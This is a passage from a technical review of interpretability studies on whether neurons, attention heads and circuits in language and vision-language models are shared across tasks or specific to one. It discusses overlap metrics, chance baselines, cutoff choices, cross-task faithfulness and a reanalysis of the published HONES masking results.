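In Llama-3.1-8B, any two of the seven tasks must have an IoU of at least 22.6%, because all seven share these 2,055 units. Han and colleagues found an average cross-domain IoU of only 3.3% in the larger Llama-3.1-70B. We would expect this difference if comparing minimal pairs misses general-purpose neurons, but the studies also used different tasks, cutoffs and types of unit, which could also explain it.

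In Qwen3-8B, suppressing all 5,529 of one task's units lowered performance on nearly every task to almost zero. Leaving the 316 common units intact largely confined the drop to that task. Suppressing the common units therefore seems to have caused most of the damage to other tasks, although the researchers don't report suppressing them alone.

Common units don't always matter this much. Gemma-3-12B has 1,310 of them, but suppressing a task's full set, including all the common units, usually had little effect on other tasks. This supports the idea that a unit can rank high on many tasks without being important for all of them. But the Qwen results are evidence against the stronger claim that general-purpose units are unimportant.

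There is also some evidence that overlap reflects related subjects. In five of the seven models, the three legal tasks overlap relatively strongly with one another, and in three of those, suppressing the units for one legal task tends to lower performance on the other two. But in four models, the legal tasks also overlap substantially with medicine and physical common sense. The researchers suggest that some units are important for reasoning in general.

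The accuracy scores in this study are not very reliable. Suppressing random units raised Qwen3-8B's score on the Swiss legal questions from 14.2% to 43.6%. The intact Gemma-4-E4B scored only 0.8% on two-option questions about physical common sense, where guessing would give about 50%. Many answers were probably in a form that the scoring didn't recognise, so a score near zero doesn't necessarily mean that a model has lost the ability to solve the problem.

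### What carries over to image tasks

Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025), in *Head Pursuit*, found a similar relationship between overlap and task relatedness in LLaVA-NeXT-7B, but for attention heads instead of neurons. They had the model classify images from six collections, including handwritten digits, house numbers, traffic signs and two collections of satellite or aerial images. For each collection, they selected the 16 heads whose outputs were best accounted for by the stored vectors for that collection's class names.

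Related collections had more selected heads in common. The heads selected for the two collections of digits overlapped substantially, as did those for the two collections of images taken from above. When Basile and colleagues reversed the sign of the outputs of heads selected for one collection, accuracy fell more on related collections than on unrelated ones. Reversing the heads for digits also made the model much worse at recognising traffic signs, many of which contain numbers. They report the same trends in three other vision-language models, including Gemma3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

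Some of this overlap follows from the selection method. Both digit collections have the digits as their class names, so the method looks for heads that write the same words. The drops in accuracy are better evidence because they show that the heads also matter for the answers. The results support a link between overlap and related image content, but they don't show whether captioning and question answering have specialised neurons, because every task here is classification with a short label as the answer.

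Han and colleagues suggest that specialisation develops because different computations would interfere with one another if they shared neurons, both when a model solves a problem and when it learns. Vision-language models should face the same interference, but this explanation for the domains is a hypothesis that the experiments on text models don't test.

A comparable test on images would need many more tasks than the four on the COCO photographs. Four tasks give only six pairs, which is too few to find out whether overlap groups related tasks together. Han and colleagues' study had 1,035 pairs. The image test would also need minimal pairs that work for images. For question answering, researchers could replace the cat in the picture with a dog and keep the question the same. For retrieval, they could keep the picture and replace the caption about a cat with one about a dog, which changes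 the correct answer from "Yes" to "No". Captioning is harder because the alternative answer is a whole sentence.

The choice of minimal pairs would again affect which neurons could appear shared. In retrieval, the pairs would usefully cancel out any neuron that promotes "Yes" equally for every caption. In the reading task, changing "MERRELL" to another word would also cancel out neurons that detect the presence of lettering, although captioning might need those neurons too. Comparing the results with a score that doesn't use minimal pairs would show how much of the apparent separation between image tasks came from using them.

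## The view that neuron overlap says little about shared function

On the third view, counting shared neurons can't show whether two tasks rely on the same mechanism, because neurons can be redundant or polysemantic. The alternative is to test directly whether the components that matter for one task are enough to perform another. Most of these tests use circuits that include attention heads, and some treat a whole feed-forward layer as a single unit, so their results apply to single neurons only indirectly.

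### Different components that can replace each other

Nikankin and colleagues studied why vision-language models often do worse on a picture than on the same problem in words. Gemma-3-12B, for example, counts words in a list correctly 89.3% of the time but objects in a picture only 73.4% of the time. They tested Gemma-3-12B, Qwen2-7B-VL and Pixtral-12B on counting and four other tasks: arithmetic with two numbers, naming the colour of an object from its place in a row, recalling a fact about a person or landmark, and judging whether a scene is happy, sad or neutral.

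They scored every attention head and feed-forward neuron at every prompt position, using a form of attribution patching with integrated gradients. The circuit for each version of a task is the smallest set of top-scoring components with a faithfulness above 80%. These circuits contain 1% to 20% of the components.

The researchers then divided each circuit into three parts. The data part covers the positions of the picture or its text equivalent, the query part covers the question, and the answer part covers the last token of the prompt. For each part, they measured the IoU between the picture and text circuits, corrected so that random circuits of the same size would score 0.

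| Part of the circuit | Average overlap between picture and text | Effect of swapping the part |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Close to 0 | Faithfulness falls to the level of random components |
| Query | 12% | Little loss |
| Answer | 38% | Little loss |

The overall average is 18%. The low figure for the query part is the most surprising, because the question is worded almost the same in both versions.

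The last column comes from a swap test. The text circuit for counting has three lists of components, $D_L$, $Q_L$ and $G_L$, for the data, query and answer parts. The picture circuit has its own lists, $D_V$, $Q_V$ and $G_V$. To test the query part, the researchers build a hybrid circuit from $D_L$, $Q_V$ and $G_L$ and run the model on text prompts. Components in the hybrid work as usual, while every other component gets the activation it had on a prompt with a different answer. If the model still favours the right answer, the query components found with pictures can replace those found with text.

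The researchers also do the reverse and average the two results:

$$\frac{1}{2}\left[F(D_L\cup Q_V\cup G_L,\;T_L)+F(D_V\cup Q_L\cup G_V,\;T_V)\right]$$

Here $F$ is faithfulness, and $T_L$ and $T_V$ are the text and picture versions of the task. The result is scaled so that 1 is the faithfulness of the original circuits and 0 is the faithfulness after swapping in random components.

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the query and answer parts are functionally equivalent across modalities, with different components implementing similar functions. The test swaps lists of components, not their activations, so no information from a picture enters a text prompt. It shows that the components on one list can support the other version of the task, but not that each component does the same thing in both.

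The components on both lists might also account for most of the swap's success. If two lists are equally long, an IoU of 38% means they share about 55 of every 100 components, and an IoU of 12% means about 21 of every 100. If those 21 were the most important, the swap could succeed even if the other 79 had little in common with the components they replaced. A stricter test would keep the shared components fixed and compare the swapped ones with random replacements.

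It's also unclear how much of the overlap comes from neurons, because the reported figure is the average of separate overlaps for heads and neurons. An overlap of 38% could mean 60% for heads and 16% for neurons, or the other way round.

For the data part, overlap and function agree, since the circuits share almost nothing and can't replace each other. A second experiment also suggests that the two versions differ in this part. The vectors for image tokens become more similar to those for the equivalent text as they pass through the layers, but only after the model has moved information from the picture to later positions. Copying the late vectors back into earlier layers raised accuracy on the picture tasks by an average of 4.6 percentage points, closing about a third of the gap with text. The researchers chose the best layers for each model and task, so this average is probably somewhat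 optimistic. Still, the improvement suggests that the rest of the model can use information from a picture if it arrives early enough in a text-like form.

These experiments compare two versions of one task, whereas the four COCO tasks use the same photograph with different instructions. The swap test could be adapted to the COCO tasks, for example by using the answer components from question answering in retrieval. If the swap worked despite low overlap, the tasks would be more closely related than their lists of top neurons suggest.

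### Similar overlap, different transfer

Cross-task faithfulness is a way to compare function between tasks. Researchers take the circuit for one task, run the model on another task's prompts and ablate everything outside the circuit. The score is

$$F = \frac{m-b'}{b-b'}$$

where $m$ is the performance with the circuit alone, $b$ is the intact model's performance, and $b'$ is its performance when it sees altered prompts with different answers.

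Before their work on linguistic form, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) compared nine tasks in this way in GPT-2 small, in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*. Their circuits consist of attention heads and whole feed-forward layers (nodes) and the connections between them (edges). Node overlap correlated with cross-task faithfulness at 0.86, so it accounted for about three quarters of the variation in faithfulness.

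This is good evidence that overlap is related to shared function. But much of the correlation may come from easy cases, such as unrelated tasks with little overlap and almost no transfer, or three versions of the same task with a lot of both. Hanna and colleagues found that overlap was a poor guide to shared function in cases between these extremes.

Their main example is two tasks whose circuits have a node overlap of 0.58. One task is to complete "Tirana, the capital of" with the right country, and the other is to complete "diamonds, and other" with a category such as "gems". The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit had a faithfulness of only 0.2 on the category task. Another pair, with a similar overlap of 0.64, had high faithfulness in both directions.

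The difference probably arises because the category circuit is much larger. Suppose one circuit has 100 nodes and another has 58, all of which are also in the larger circuit. The smaller circuit lacks 42 of the larger one's nodes, and the IoU is 0.58. IoU is the same in both directions, so it can't show which circuit would work for the other task.

Hanna and colleagues also tried a directional measure, the share of one circuit's nodes or edges that the other circuit contains. It reflected the category circuit's wide coverage but overstated the similarity between other pairs of tasks, such as naming categories and choosing a later year.

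A simple count also gives every component equal weight. In one task, GPT-2 must work out which of two people receives an object. Hanna and colleagues found a circuit for this task with 0% faithfulness, even though it contained at least 90% of the nodes in an earlier, manually identified circuit. In a grammar task, one method's circuits performed badly despite overlapping heavily with better ones, probably because they lacked a single edge from the input to the first feed-forward layer.

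In *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) applied the same test to ten tasks in five text-only models. They kept the top 2.5% of edges for each task, so every circuit in a model has the same number of edges. The table gives some of their results for Qwen3-8B.

| Circuit found with | Tested on | Faithfulness | Faithfulness of the tested task's own circuit |
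|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic in numerals | Arithmetic in words | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Arithmetic in words | Arithmetic in numerals | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Choosing "he" or "she" | Naming a category | 0.53 | 0.94 |
| Naming a category | Choosing "he" or "she" | 0.08 | 1.01 |
| Parsing an expression | Parsing a sentence | 0.14 | 0.69 |
| Parsing a sentence | Parsing an expression | 0.18 | 0.57 |

The arithmetic circuits work about equally well whether the problem is written in symbols ("2 * 1 + 3") or in words ("two times one plus three"). Neither parsing circuit transfers well to the other parsing task, even though these tasks seem to have more in common, because both require the model to find which parts belong together. In "6 + 2 * 5", the model has to choose "2 * 5" as the first part to calculate, and in "many students study", it has to choose "students" as the main word of the smallest phrase.

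The pronoun and category circuits show asymmetry more clearly than the example Hanna and colleagues found. The pronoun circuit does fairly well at naming categories, but the category circuit is almost useless for pronouns. Both circuits have the same number of edges, so size can't explain the difference.

The study as a whole also partly supports the second view. The circuits group mainly by domain, and the calculation circuits transfer poorly to the purely linguistic tasks, as we would expect if models have specialised components for arithmetic and language. But Kisako and colleagues warn that low overlap doesn't show that two tasks use independent mechanisms, because both may depend heavily on a few shared edges.

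Cross-task faithfulness also has problems. The subject-verb agreement circuit has a faithfulness of 0.31 on parsing arithmetic expressions, higher than the sentence-parsing circuit's 0.18. The main test scores only the first token of the answer, such as the "2" in "2 * 5". The agreement circuit did worse when the researchers scored the whole answer.

Circuit size can also affect how much transfer is measured between tasks. A circuit for spelling out "2 * 1 + 3" in words had a faithfulness of 0.48 when tested on calculating the answer, even though spelling requires no calculation. Transfer from the spelling circuits fell when the researchers replaced them with the smallest circuits that reached a faithfulness of 0.85 on their own spelling tasks. Some of the apparent transfer may therefore have come from edges that the spelling tasks didn't need.

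### Several circuits for one task

If a model has several ways to perform a task, researchers could find different components for two tasks even if both rely on the same functions. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for alternative circuits for individual tasks in GPT-2. Their main example is working out who receives an object. After "Friends Jason and Dustin found a necklace at the office. Dustin gave it to", the model should give "Jason" a higher probability than "Dustin".

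The researchers searched for a small set of edges that could do the task with all other edges set to zero. They then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing edges from the first circuit. The two circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 edges, each less than 4% of the total, and both choose the right name in 100% of the examples. They share only 96 edges, an IoU of 4.1%.

The researchers found similar pairs for eight other tasks, with overlaps of 5.1% to 11.0% and accuracies of at least 91.3%. The penalty greatly reduces the overlap. Without it, two searches on the names task produced circuits that overlapped by 18.5%, which is still far from 100% even though the model, task and method were the same.

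Chen and colleagues argue that many distinct mechanisms can support the same task, but their own results suggest that these mechanisms rely heavily on a few shared edges. Across 20 searches with the penalty, the circuits used 7,382 different edges in total, and only 11 edges were in every circuit. Those 11 edges alone gave an accuracy of over 90%, and just three of them gave 86.7%. Removing the three edges from the circuits lowered average accuracy to 52.3%, close to guessing. When the researchers excluded these edges from the search, they couldn't find a circuit for the whole task with an accuracy above 80%.

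The researchers reply that the three edges aren't essential if the task is split in two by the order in which the names first appear. They found small, accurate circuits without those edges for each half, which shows that GPT-2 has other ways to handle particular kinds of prompt. For the original task, however, circuits with 4% overlap seem to depend on the same small core, so the low overlap makes them look more independent than they are.

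The core may also solve the task through a shortcut. Its three edges form a single path from the input through the first feed-forward layer and one attention head to the output. With all other edges set to zero, the head receives no information about which words to attend to. The path might still work by making the repeated name less likely, because the wrong name always appears twice before the answer and the right name only once. Even if a circuit can do the task alone, the intact model may not rely on it.

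For the same reason, it is hard to know whether all these circuits are active in normal use. Earlier studies found backup heads in GPT-2 that stay mostly inactive until researchers ablate the main ones. Chen and colleagues say their alternative circuits differ because they are already active in the intact model. But the researchers tested each circuit by setting the model's other edges to zero, which isn't normal operation.

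They also argue mathematically that alternative circuits should be common. If each edge adds roughly a fixed amount to the output, a circuit's effect is the sum of its edges' contributions. The number of possible circuits grows very quickly with the number of edges available. There are about 848 million ways to choose 10 edges from 40. If the outputs could differ in only a million distinguishable ways, many circuits would have to produce nearly the same output. With enough edges to choose from, some of these circuits would also share very few edges.

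This argument shows only that different circuits can agree with each other. It would also hold for two circuits that give the same wrong answer. To conclude that the circuits match the intact model, Chen and colleagues must assume that removing the other edges changes the output very little. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the argument that accurate alternative circuits exist.

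### What this means for single neurons

The two circuits have an edge overlap of 4.1% but a node overlap of 64.2%, so they mostly use the same heads and feed-forward layers but connect them differently. The 4.1% is therefore not the proportion of neurons they share. The node overlap is less impressive than it looks, because the circuits contain 67.7% and 73.0% of all nodes, and random sets of those sizes would have an overlap of about 54%.

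Each feed-forward layer in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons, but the study treats it as one node, so if both circuits include a layer, they share all its neurons. The different edges give the layer different inputs, so the same neuron can have a different activation in each circuit. The experiment doesn't show which of these neurons matter, or whether two separate sets of neurons could do the task.

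A task-critical set may not be the only set of neurons that could support a task. Suppose a model could name objects using either of two groups of neurons. The first group might rank higher for question answering and the second for captioning because of small differences between the prompts. The two task-critical sets would then overlap little, even though both tasks need the same function and could use either group.

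LLaVA kept most of its performance when Wang and colleagues masked the top 1% of neurons, so lower-ranked neurons can support some of it. Researchers could adapt Chen and colleagues' method to test whether different sets of neurons can support the same task. They would search for a small set that is sufficient for captioning, then search again with a penalty for choosing neurons from the first set.

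The three core edges also show how redundancy can hide important components from ablation. Removing any one of them from the intact GPT-2 lowered accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points, but removing any two lowered it by about 68 points. This is hard to explain, because the edges form a single path and removing one should already disable it. Perhaps the head or the first layer also affects the answer through other edges. In any case, researchers have to ablate neurons in combination to find redundant ones.

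### Features instead of neurons

Some researchers think the neuron is the wrong unit to study. They argue that a model represents concepts as features, which are directions in activation space, and that a feature usually involves many neurons. A neuron can then be polysemantic because it takes part in several unrelated features.

Suppose that a feature for lettering gives two neurons activations of 1 and 1, while a feature for animals gives them activations of 1 and −1. If reading uses the first feature and captioning uses the second, both neurons matter for both tasks, so the tasks' overlap is 100% even though they have no feature in common. Overlap can also miss a feature that two tasks share. If the feature is spread thinly over a thousand neurons, it may not put any of them in the top 1% for either task.

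Researchers look for features with sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions:

$$z \approx b + \sum_j f_j d_j$$

Here $z$ is a vector of activations, $b$ is a constant vector, $d_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, and $f_j$ is how strongly that feature is present. Training keeps all but a few of the $f_j$ at zero for any one input.

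Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025) applied this method to CLIP in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*. They found the learned features were much more likely than CLIP's original neurons to respond to a single concept, which can make them easier to interpret. Changing features in CLIP's image encoder also changed what LLaVA wrote about a picture, although the researchers left its language model unchanged. But the study concerns the image encoder, whereas researchers usually look for shared neurons in the decoder, and it doesn't compare the features that different tasks rely on.

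A common reply is that features aren't the one correct unit either. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders on the same activations from Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting point. With a dictionary of about 131,000 features, only about 30% were the same across runs. Neurons at least stay the same each time researchers analyse a model. If two tasks shared few features, researchers would still have to check whether another dictionary gave the same result, and whether one task's features were enough for the other.

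## Whether overlap survives chance, cutoffs and group size

An overlap of 16% between two tasks could be far more than two random sets of neurons would share, but still far less than two rankings of neurons for the same task would share. Researchers need both comparisons to interpret the number.

### Measuring overlap

A common alternative to intersection over union (IoU) is intersection over minimum (IoM). For two sets of neurons $A$ and $B$, it divides the number of shared neurons by the size of the smaller set:

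$$\mathrm{IoM}=\frac{|A\cap B|}{\min(|A|,|B|)}$$

IoU and IoM rank pairs of tasks in the same order when the sets are equal in size, but the order can differ when they aren't. If a set of 100 neurons lies entirely inside a set of 500, the IoU is 20% and the IoM is 100%.

IoM is useful when one task includes another. In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) used both measures to compare a small transformer's circuits for ten string-editing operations. The "copy" operation returns a sequence unchanged, and "echo" returns it with the last symbol repeated. The circuit for "echo" also did well on "copy", as we would expect if echoing a sequence includes copying it. But IoM favours large sets. A set containing 73% of a model's components would have an average IoM of 73% with smaller sets chosen at random.

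A correction for chance rescales the IoU:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_c=\frac{\mathrm{IoU}-r}{1-r}$$

Here $r$ is the average IoU of random sets with the same sizes as $A$ and $B$. The result is 0 for a chance overlap and 1 for identical sets.

Nikankin and colleagues use this correction because larger circuits overlap more by chance. Their circuits contain an average of 7% of the components for text tasks and 15% for picture tasks, which need more components because images have more tokens. Two random sets of those sizes would have an IoU of about 5%.

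The correction doesn't adjust for the highest overlap that sets of different sizes can reach. If every component of a 7% circuit were also in a 15% circuit, the IoU would be 47% and the corrected value 44%. A low value can therefore partly reflect the difference in size. This is probably less of a problem at the last token of the prompt, where both versions have a single position.

### What chance predicts

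The top 1% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's 352,256 neurons contains about 3,523. If the sets for two tasks were unrelated, each neuron in one set would have a 1% chance of being in the other, and they would share about 35:

$$\frac{3{,}523^2}{352{,}256}\approx 35$$

The overlap expected by chance gives an IoU of 0.5%. The number of shared neurons would vary between random draws, with a standard deviation of about 6. If two tasks share 1,000 neurons, their union has 6,046 and their IoU is 16.5%, or 16.1% after correcting for chance.

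Important neurons tend to cluster in certain layers, which raises the chance overlap. If all the selected neurons are in the same half of the layers, the expected number of shared neurons doubles to about 70. More generally, if the two tasks have $a_l$ and $b_l$ selected neurons among the 11,008 in layer $l$, the expected number is

$$\sum_l \frac{a_l b_l}{11{,}008}$$

Even if both sets were confined to the same four layers and spread evenly across them, they would share only about 282 neurons by chance, an IoU of 4.2%.

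In the text-only models that Han and colleagues studied, the cutoff of 0.1% gives a chance IoU of 0.05%, so the average of 3.0% for tasks in different domains is about 60 times the chance level. Neurons from all four domains are concentrated in the same middle and late layers, which raises the overlap expected by chance. But even if every selected neuron were in the same tenth of the layers, the chance IoU would be only 0.5%. Tasks in different domains therefore overlap little, but more than unrelated sets of neurons would.

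Chance is even less likely to explain neurons shared by three or four tasks. If the four sets in LLaVA were unrelated, we would expect about 35 neurons in each two-task group, 0.35 in each three-task group and 0.0035 in the four-task group. The four-task group in HONES can't be empty, because masking it lowered every score in both models.

However, exceeding chance is a low standard. A neuron with a long output vector can have large changes in write-in for any target, so it may rank high for several unrelated tasks. Random draws of neurons don't account for this, even when researchers match them by layer.

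A better baseline would be to pair each photograph with the caption of another and rank the neurons again by the same method. If the real captioning set shares 1,000 neurons with question answering and the mismatched set shares 800, most of the overlap doesn't depend on the caption matching the picture. It might come from general features of captions or from the scoring method.

### How the cutoff changes the answer

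Overlap can rise or fall as the cutoff includes more neurons, depending on where the shared neurons are in the rankings. For one hypothetical pair of tasks in LLaVA, the same 500 neurons fill the top 500 places in both rankings, in unrelated orders, and the rest of the rankings are unrelated. Overlap is complete at a cutoff of 500 and falls just beyond it. For a second hypothetical pair, the top 500 neurons are different for each task, but the same 3,000 neurons fill the next 3,000 places in both rankings, so overlap rises from zero at a cutoff of 500 to 3,000 of 3,500 neurons at a cutoff of 3,500.

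| Cutoff | Neurons per task | IoU by chance (%) | First pair: IoU (%) | Second pair: IoU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 352 | 0.05 | 54 | 0 |
| 1% | 3,523 | 0.5 | 8 | 74 |
| 5% | 17,613 | 2.6 | 4 | 11 |

With a cutoff of 0.1%, the first pair looks closely related and the second looks unrelated, but at 1% the second pair has about nine times as much overlap as the first. Correcting for chance doesn't remove this reversal, because the two cutoffs measure different parts of the rankings.

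The cutoff also makes it hard to compare studies. In Tanwar and Atanasova's reward models, helpfulness and harmlessness shared nearly half of their top 10% of neurons, about five times the 10% expected by chance. Two LLaVA tasks that share 1,000 neurons have only 28% of their top 1% in common, but that is 28 times the 1% expected by chance.

Researchers can address the problem by reporting results at several cutoffs. Han and colleagues repeated their overlap analysis with cutoffs from 0.05% to 5% and found the same grouping. Wang and colleagues tested between 5 and 50 attention heads when they designed HONES, but they report the groups of neurons only for the top 1%, so question answering might look less like a hub at 0.2% or 3%.

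### How well a ranking agrees with itself

A task-critical set is estimated from a limited number of examples. If researchers used different photographs, some neurons near the cutoff would drop out and others would take their place. The measured overlap between two tasks would therefore probably be below 100%, even if both tasks depended on the same neurons.

Split-half reliability measures this limit. Researchers could divide the 7,000 photographs used for finding neurons into two halves, rank the neurons for captioning on each half, and count the neurons that appear in both top 1% sets. If the sets share 2,400 of their 3,523 neurons, the IoU is 52%. An IoU of 16.5% between captioning and question answering then looks larger, because 52% is about the most we could expect from sets found with 3,500 photographs each. If the two captioning sets shared only 1,000 neurons, an overlap of 1,000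 between the tasks would be no evidence that the tasks differ.

The comparison between tasks should also use different halves of the data. All four COCO tasks use the same pool of photographs, so an unusual group of pictures could raise the same neuron's rank for several tasks at once. Ranking captioning neurons on one half and question-answering neurons on the other removes this source of overlap.

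Suppose the two halves share 2,400 neurons for captioning and 2,600 for question answering, and captioning on one half shares 900 with question answering on the other. The overlap between tasks is then 900 out of a possible total of about 2,500, or 36%. Dividing by the full set of 3,523 would give 26%.

Unreliable rankings also cause shared neurons to be mislabeled as task-specific. Suppose a neuron matters for two tasks, and each ranking has a 70% chance of including it. If the errors are independent, both rankings include it 49% of the time, exactly one does 42% of the time, and neither does 9% of the time. Among such neurons that appear in at least one set, nearly half would be labeled task-specific. A group of "task-specific" neurons could therefore contain many shared ones, which would make the two kinds look more alike when researchers mask them.

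The effect can differ between tasks. If the ranking for question answering is more reliable than the others, its set will tend to overlap more with every other set, which could make it look like a hub. Wang and colleagues report no split-half comparison. To measure the speed of HONES, they ranked neurons for question answering ten times on random samples of 200 examples, but they report only the running times. The overlap between those ten rankings would provide a similar check of how stable the method is on small samples.

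Han and colleagues also checked whether their six models agreed with each other. For each pair of models, they measured how similarly the two ranked pairs of tasks by overlap. Kendall's τ, a rank correlation, averaged 0.70, which means that, ignoring ties, two models agreed about 85% of the time on which of two task pairs overlapped more. For the ablation results, the average was 0.59, or about 80% agreement. The pattern is therefore unlikely to come from noise in one model's rankings. But all the models worked on the same tasks, so a peculiarity of the prompts could affect every model in the same way.

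Agreement shows only that a method is consistent, because a biased score can select the same wrong neurons each time. Mondorf and colleagues tested correctness more directly by writing programs for four of their string operations and converting them into transformer weights, so they knew which components each operation required. Their method recovered all the required components. These models are much simpler than LLaVA, but a similar test could show whether a score systematically misses early neurons or ranks those with long output vectors too highly.

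### Recounting the HONES groups

The claim that shared neurons matter most is based on only the most damaging of the seven shared groups for each task. The results look different when all seven groups are included. The averages and totals in this table are new, calculated from the drops that the paper by Wang and colleagues reports for each group.

| Model and task | Drop for task-specific neurons (%) | Second most damaging shared group (%) | Average of the seven shared groups (%) | Total of all eight groups (%) | Drop when the whole top 1% is masked (%) |
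|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, question answering | 5.90 | 1.40 | 2.39 | 22.60 | 27.30 |
| LLaVA, reading text | 6.50 | 4.50 | 2.46 | 23.70 | 19.00 |
| LLaVA, captioning | 6.20 | 5.00 | 3.09 | 27.80 | 19.80 |
| LLaVA, retrieval | 2.72 | 1.20 | 1.03 | 9.92 | 7.43 |
| Qwen, question answering | 14.80 | 5.20 | 7.07 | 64.31 | 36.50 |
| Qwen, reading text | 9.20 | 5.80 | 3.40 | 33.00 | 21.00 |
| Qwen, captioning | 7.35 | 6.10 | 4.08 | 35.92 | 24.80 |
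| Qwen, retrieval | 1.80 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 8.11 | 5.35 |

In each case, only one shared group does more damage than the task-specific neurons, which do 1.8 to 2.7 times as much damage as the average shared group. The group shared by all four tasks ranks between second and fifth among the seven shared groups.

The groups that leave out question answering have almost no effect. Reading, captioning and retrieval each have three such groups, which gives 18 results across the two models. The largest drop is 2.7%, and the score improves in ten of the 18. So a group of neurons can be shared across tasks without being important.

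In seven of the eight cases, the drops from masking each group separately add up to more than the drop from masking the whole set. This can happen when different groups affect the same pictures. If masking either of two groups makes the model fail on 20 pictures, and 15 of those pictures are the same for both groups, the separate losses total 40 but the combined loss may be only 25.

LLaVA's question answering is the exception, where the individual drops total 22.6% and the combined drop is 27.3%. Some groups there may compensate for each other, so the model fails on certain questions only when it loses several groups at once. Both overlapping damage and this redundancy could also be present in the other cases, with the overlap having the larger effect.

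### Damage per neuron

Supporters of the first view could reply that the shared groups are smaller, so the damage per shared neuron may be greater. This is a good objection to comparing group averages. Wang and colleagues chart the group sizes but give no counts in their text or tables.

Most task-critical neurons are task-specific, but they may still be a minority of each task's set, because a shared neuron counts once in the total but belongs to at least two sets. If half of all task-critical neurons in LLaVA were task-specific and each of the rest were shared by exactly two tasks, the average task would have 1,174 task-specific neurons and 2,349 shared ones.

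We can still make a rough estimate from the published drops if we treat the groups' effects as additive. In LLaVA's question answering, the task-specific neurons account for 5.9 of the total drop of 22.6, or 26%. If they make up more than 26% of the task's set, they contribute less to the drop per neuron than the shared ones. For the other seven cases, this threshold is between 20% and 28%.

In the example where half of all task-critical neurons are task-specific, task-specific neurons make up 33% of the average task's set. The true share is probably higher, since Wang and colleagues describe the shared neurons as a small fraction. For most tasks, disabling shared neurons therefore probably does more damage per neuron than disabling task-specific ones. This is least certain for question answering, because the shared neurons are concentrated in task groups that include it, so its set has fewer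 task-specific neurons. The estimate is also rough because the performance drops aren't really additive.

Even if disabling shared neurons does more damage per neuron, the reason might be that they rank higher within each task's set, rather than that they are shared. If most shared neurons are in the top 1,000 for captioning and most caption-specific neurons rank between 2,000 and 3,500, we would expect a difference in damage anyway. Researchers could check this by comparing shared and task-specific neurons with similar ranks.

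### Picking the worst of seven groups

Choosing the most damaging of seven groups exaggerates its effect, because the chosen group's measured drop is likely to be too high by chance. This bias depends on how much the measurements vary. Wang and colleagues report no margins of error for the groups, but their test of steering, which scales the activations of chosen neurons to improve the model, gives a rough idea of the variation. They compared steered and unsteered versions of LLaVA on 1,000 random samples of 500 test pictures. The difference had a standard deviation of 1.00 percentage point for question answering and 0.90 for captioning.

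With all 3,000 test pictures, the standard deviations should be about 0.41 and 0.37 points. That is 0.6% of the intact score for question answering and 2.9% for captioning, where the intact score is much lower. Masking may produce more or less variation than steering, but many of the small differences between captioning groups are probably noise.

Suppose each of the seven shared groups truly lowers the captioning score by 5%, and each measurement has a standard error of 2.9%. The largest of seven independent measurements would average about 8.9%. A task-specific group with a true drop of 6% does more damage than any of the shared groups, but it would usually appear less damaging than the shared group with the largest measured drop.

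Most of the gaps in the HONES results are too large for noise alone to be a likely explanation. In LLaVA's captioning, the most damaging shared group causes a drop of 14.3%, compared with 5.0% for the next one. If the most damaging group were random, the odds of the same group coming first in both models on all four tasks would be 1 in 2,401, although the models' errors may not be entirely independent because both were tested on the same pictures.

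Choosing the most damaging group on the 2,000 tuning photographs and measuring its effect on the 3,000 held-out test photographs would remove the bias from noise. The two collections should contain similar pictures, because a group's effect depends on what the pictures show. Masking the group of neurons that captioning shares with both question answering and reading lowered LLaVA's captioning score by 14.30%, but by only 4.37% when Wang and colleagues covered the text in the photographs. For the group that captioning shares only with question answering, the drop rose from 5.00% to 11.00%.

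Even with held-out photographs, the comparison would give shared neurons seven chances to produce a damaging group and task-specific neurons only one. Researchers could make it fairer by drawing seven groups of task-specific neurons that match the shared groups in size and roughly in rank. They would pick the most damaging group of each kind on the tuning photographs, then compare the two on the test photographs. To run this test, the public code from Wang and colleagues would mainly need a new way of choosing the groups.

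## Whether neurons are shared for content or for answer format

Two tasks can share important neurons because they require the same understanding of the picture, or because their answers use similar words. A model has to recognise the cat both to name the animal in a photograph and to judge whether a caption about a cat is accurate, so neurons that represent cats could matter for both tasks. But neurons that help produce "Yes" could matter for judging that caption and for answering whether a shop is open, even though the answers depend on different parts of the picture.

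Question answering may look like a hub because its answers include "yes", numbers, object names and words copied from signs. It therefore uses the answer words of retrieval, captioning and reading, and could share neurons with all three even if it had no special role in visual understanding.

### The Yes/No hypothesis

In retrieval, the model answers "Yes" or "No" for each caption. The question-answering task uses VQAv2, a set of questions about COCO photographs, and many of these questions also have yes/no answers.

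HONES scores a neuron by how much it promotes the target answer and how much this depends on the important attention heads. For a correct caption, the target is "Yes". For a question such as "Is the cat on a shoe?", it may be "yes", whose stored vector is probably similar to that of "Yes". A neuron that promotes "Yes" when the heads carry information about a request for a yes/no answer could therefore rank high for both tasks. This is a hypothesis that Wang and colleagues don't test.

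The size of the problem depends on how many of the questions are yes/no. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) introduced VQAv2 to stop models from answering without using the image. VQAv2 balances "yes" and "no" more evenly than the first version did, but "yes" is still the most common answer. Always answering "yes" scores 24.04% on the validation set, so "yes" must earn at least partial credit on at least about a quarter of the questions. Questions answered "no" add to the yes/no total.

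We can roughly estimate that total from a related collection of questions about clipart scenes. In *Yin and Yang* (2015), 24,396 of the 60,000 training questions (about 41%) are yes/no questions. The share could differ for the COCO photographs in the HONES experiment, which all contain text and have one question each.

The retrieval results rule out the simplest version of the hypothesis, that the shared neurons only promote "Yes" equally for every caption. Such neurons wouldn't affect the ranking, but masking the neurons shared with question answering lowered the retrieval score in both models. At least some of the shared neurons must therefore affect correct and incorrect captions differently.

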